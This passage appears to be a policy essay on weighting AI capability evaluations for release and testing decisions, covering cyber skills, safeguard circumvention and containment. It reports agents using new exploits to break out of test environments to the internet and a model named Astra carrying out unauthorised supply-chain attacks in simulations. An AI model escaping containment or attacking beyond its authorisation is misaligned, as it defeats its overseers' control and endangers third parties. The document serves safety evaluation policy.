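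For release decisions, each part's weight should reflect who will get the model and what help they already have. Skill at finding flaws deserves less weight if defenders will benefit from it, and it could even count in favour of releasing the model to them first. The developer should test the model with the safeguards that customers will face, and separately test how easily an attacker can get around them. If it plans to publish the model's weights, it should use the scores from tests without safeguards, because users can often remove them. The cost of an attack matters too, since most criminals won't pay for one that loses money.

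Decisions about testing should depend on whether the model could break out of the test environment, or do harm if somebody had accidentally left a way out. Most of the considerations above don't apply, because a model that breaks out is no less dangerous if defenders would find it useful, and the developer is already paying for the computing.

Past incidents suggest that which skill matters most depends on the mistake testers make. OpenAI's agents needed new exploits to reach the internet, while the models in Anthropic's incidents already had access, so what they chose to do next mattered more. Testers can't know in advance which mistake they will make, so the strongest-score rule makes more sense for testing than for release. It would put all three invented models in stricter isolation, including A, which might deserve an early release to defenders.

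Tests run before a testing decision should also measure a model's willingness to break rules, but a good result shouldn't lead to looser security. Astra behaved much better than Sol in OpenAI's exploit-writing test. But AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra compared well in one test and badly in the other, so neither is a general measure of how it will behave. A developer that averaged the two results could get a reassuring score for a model that behaved badly in one test.

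One objection to separate weights is that they give developers another number to adjust when a result is inconvenient. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing both sets of weights before testing and the score for each skill afterwards. They wouldn't have to run every test twice, because most of the results can go into both calculations. The exceptions are tests of safeguards, which matter mainly for release, and tests of the isolation, which a developer has to finish before it runs the model.
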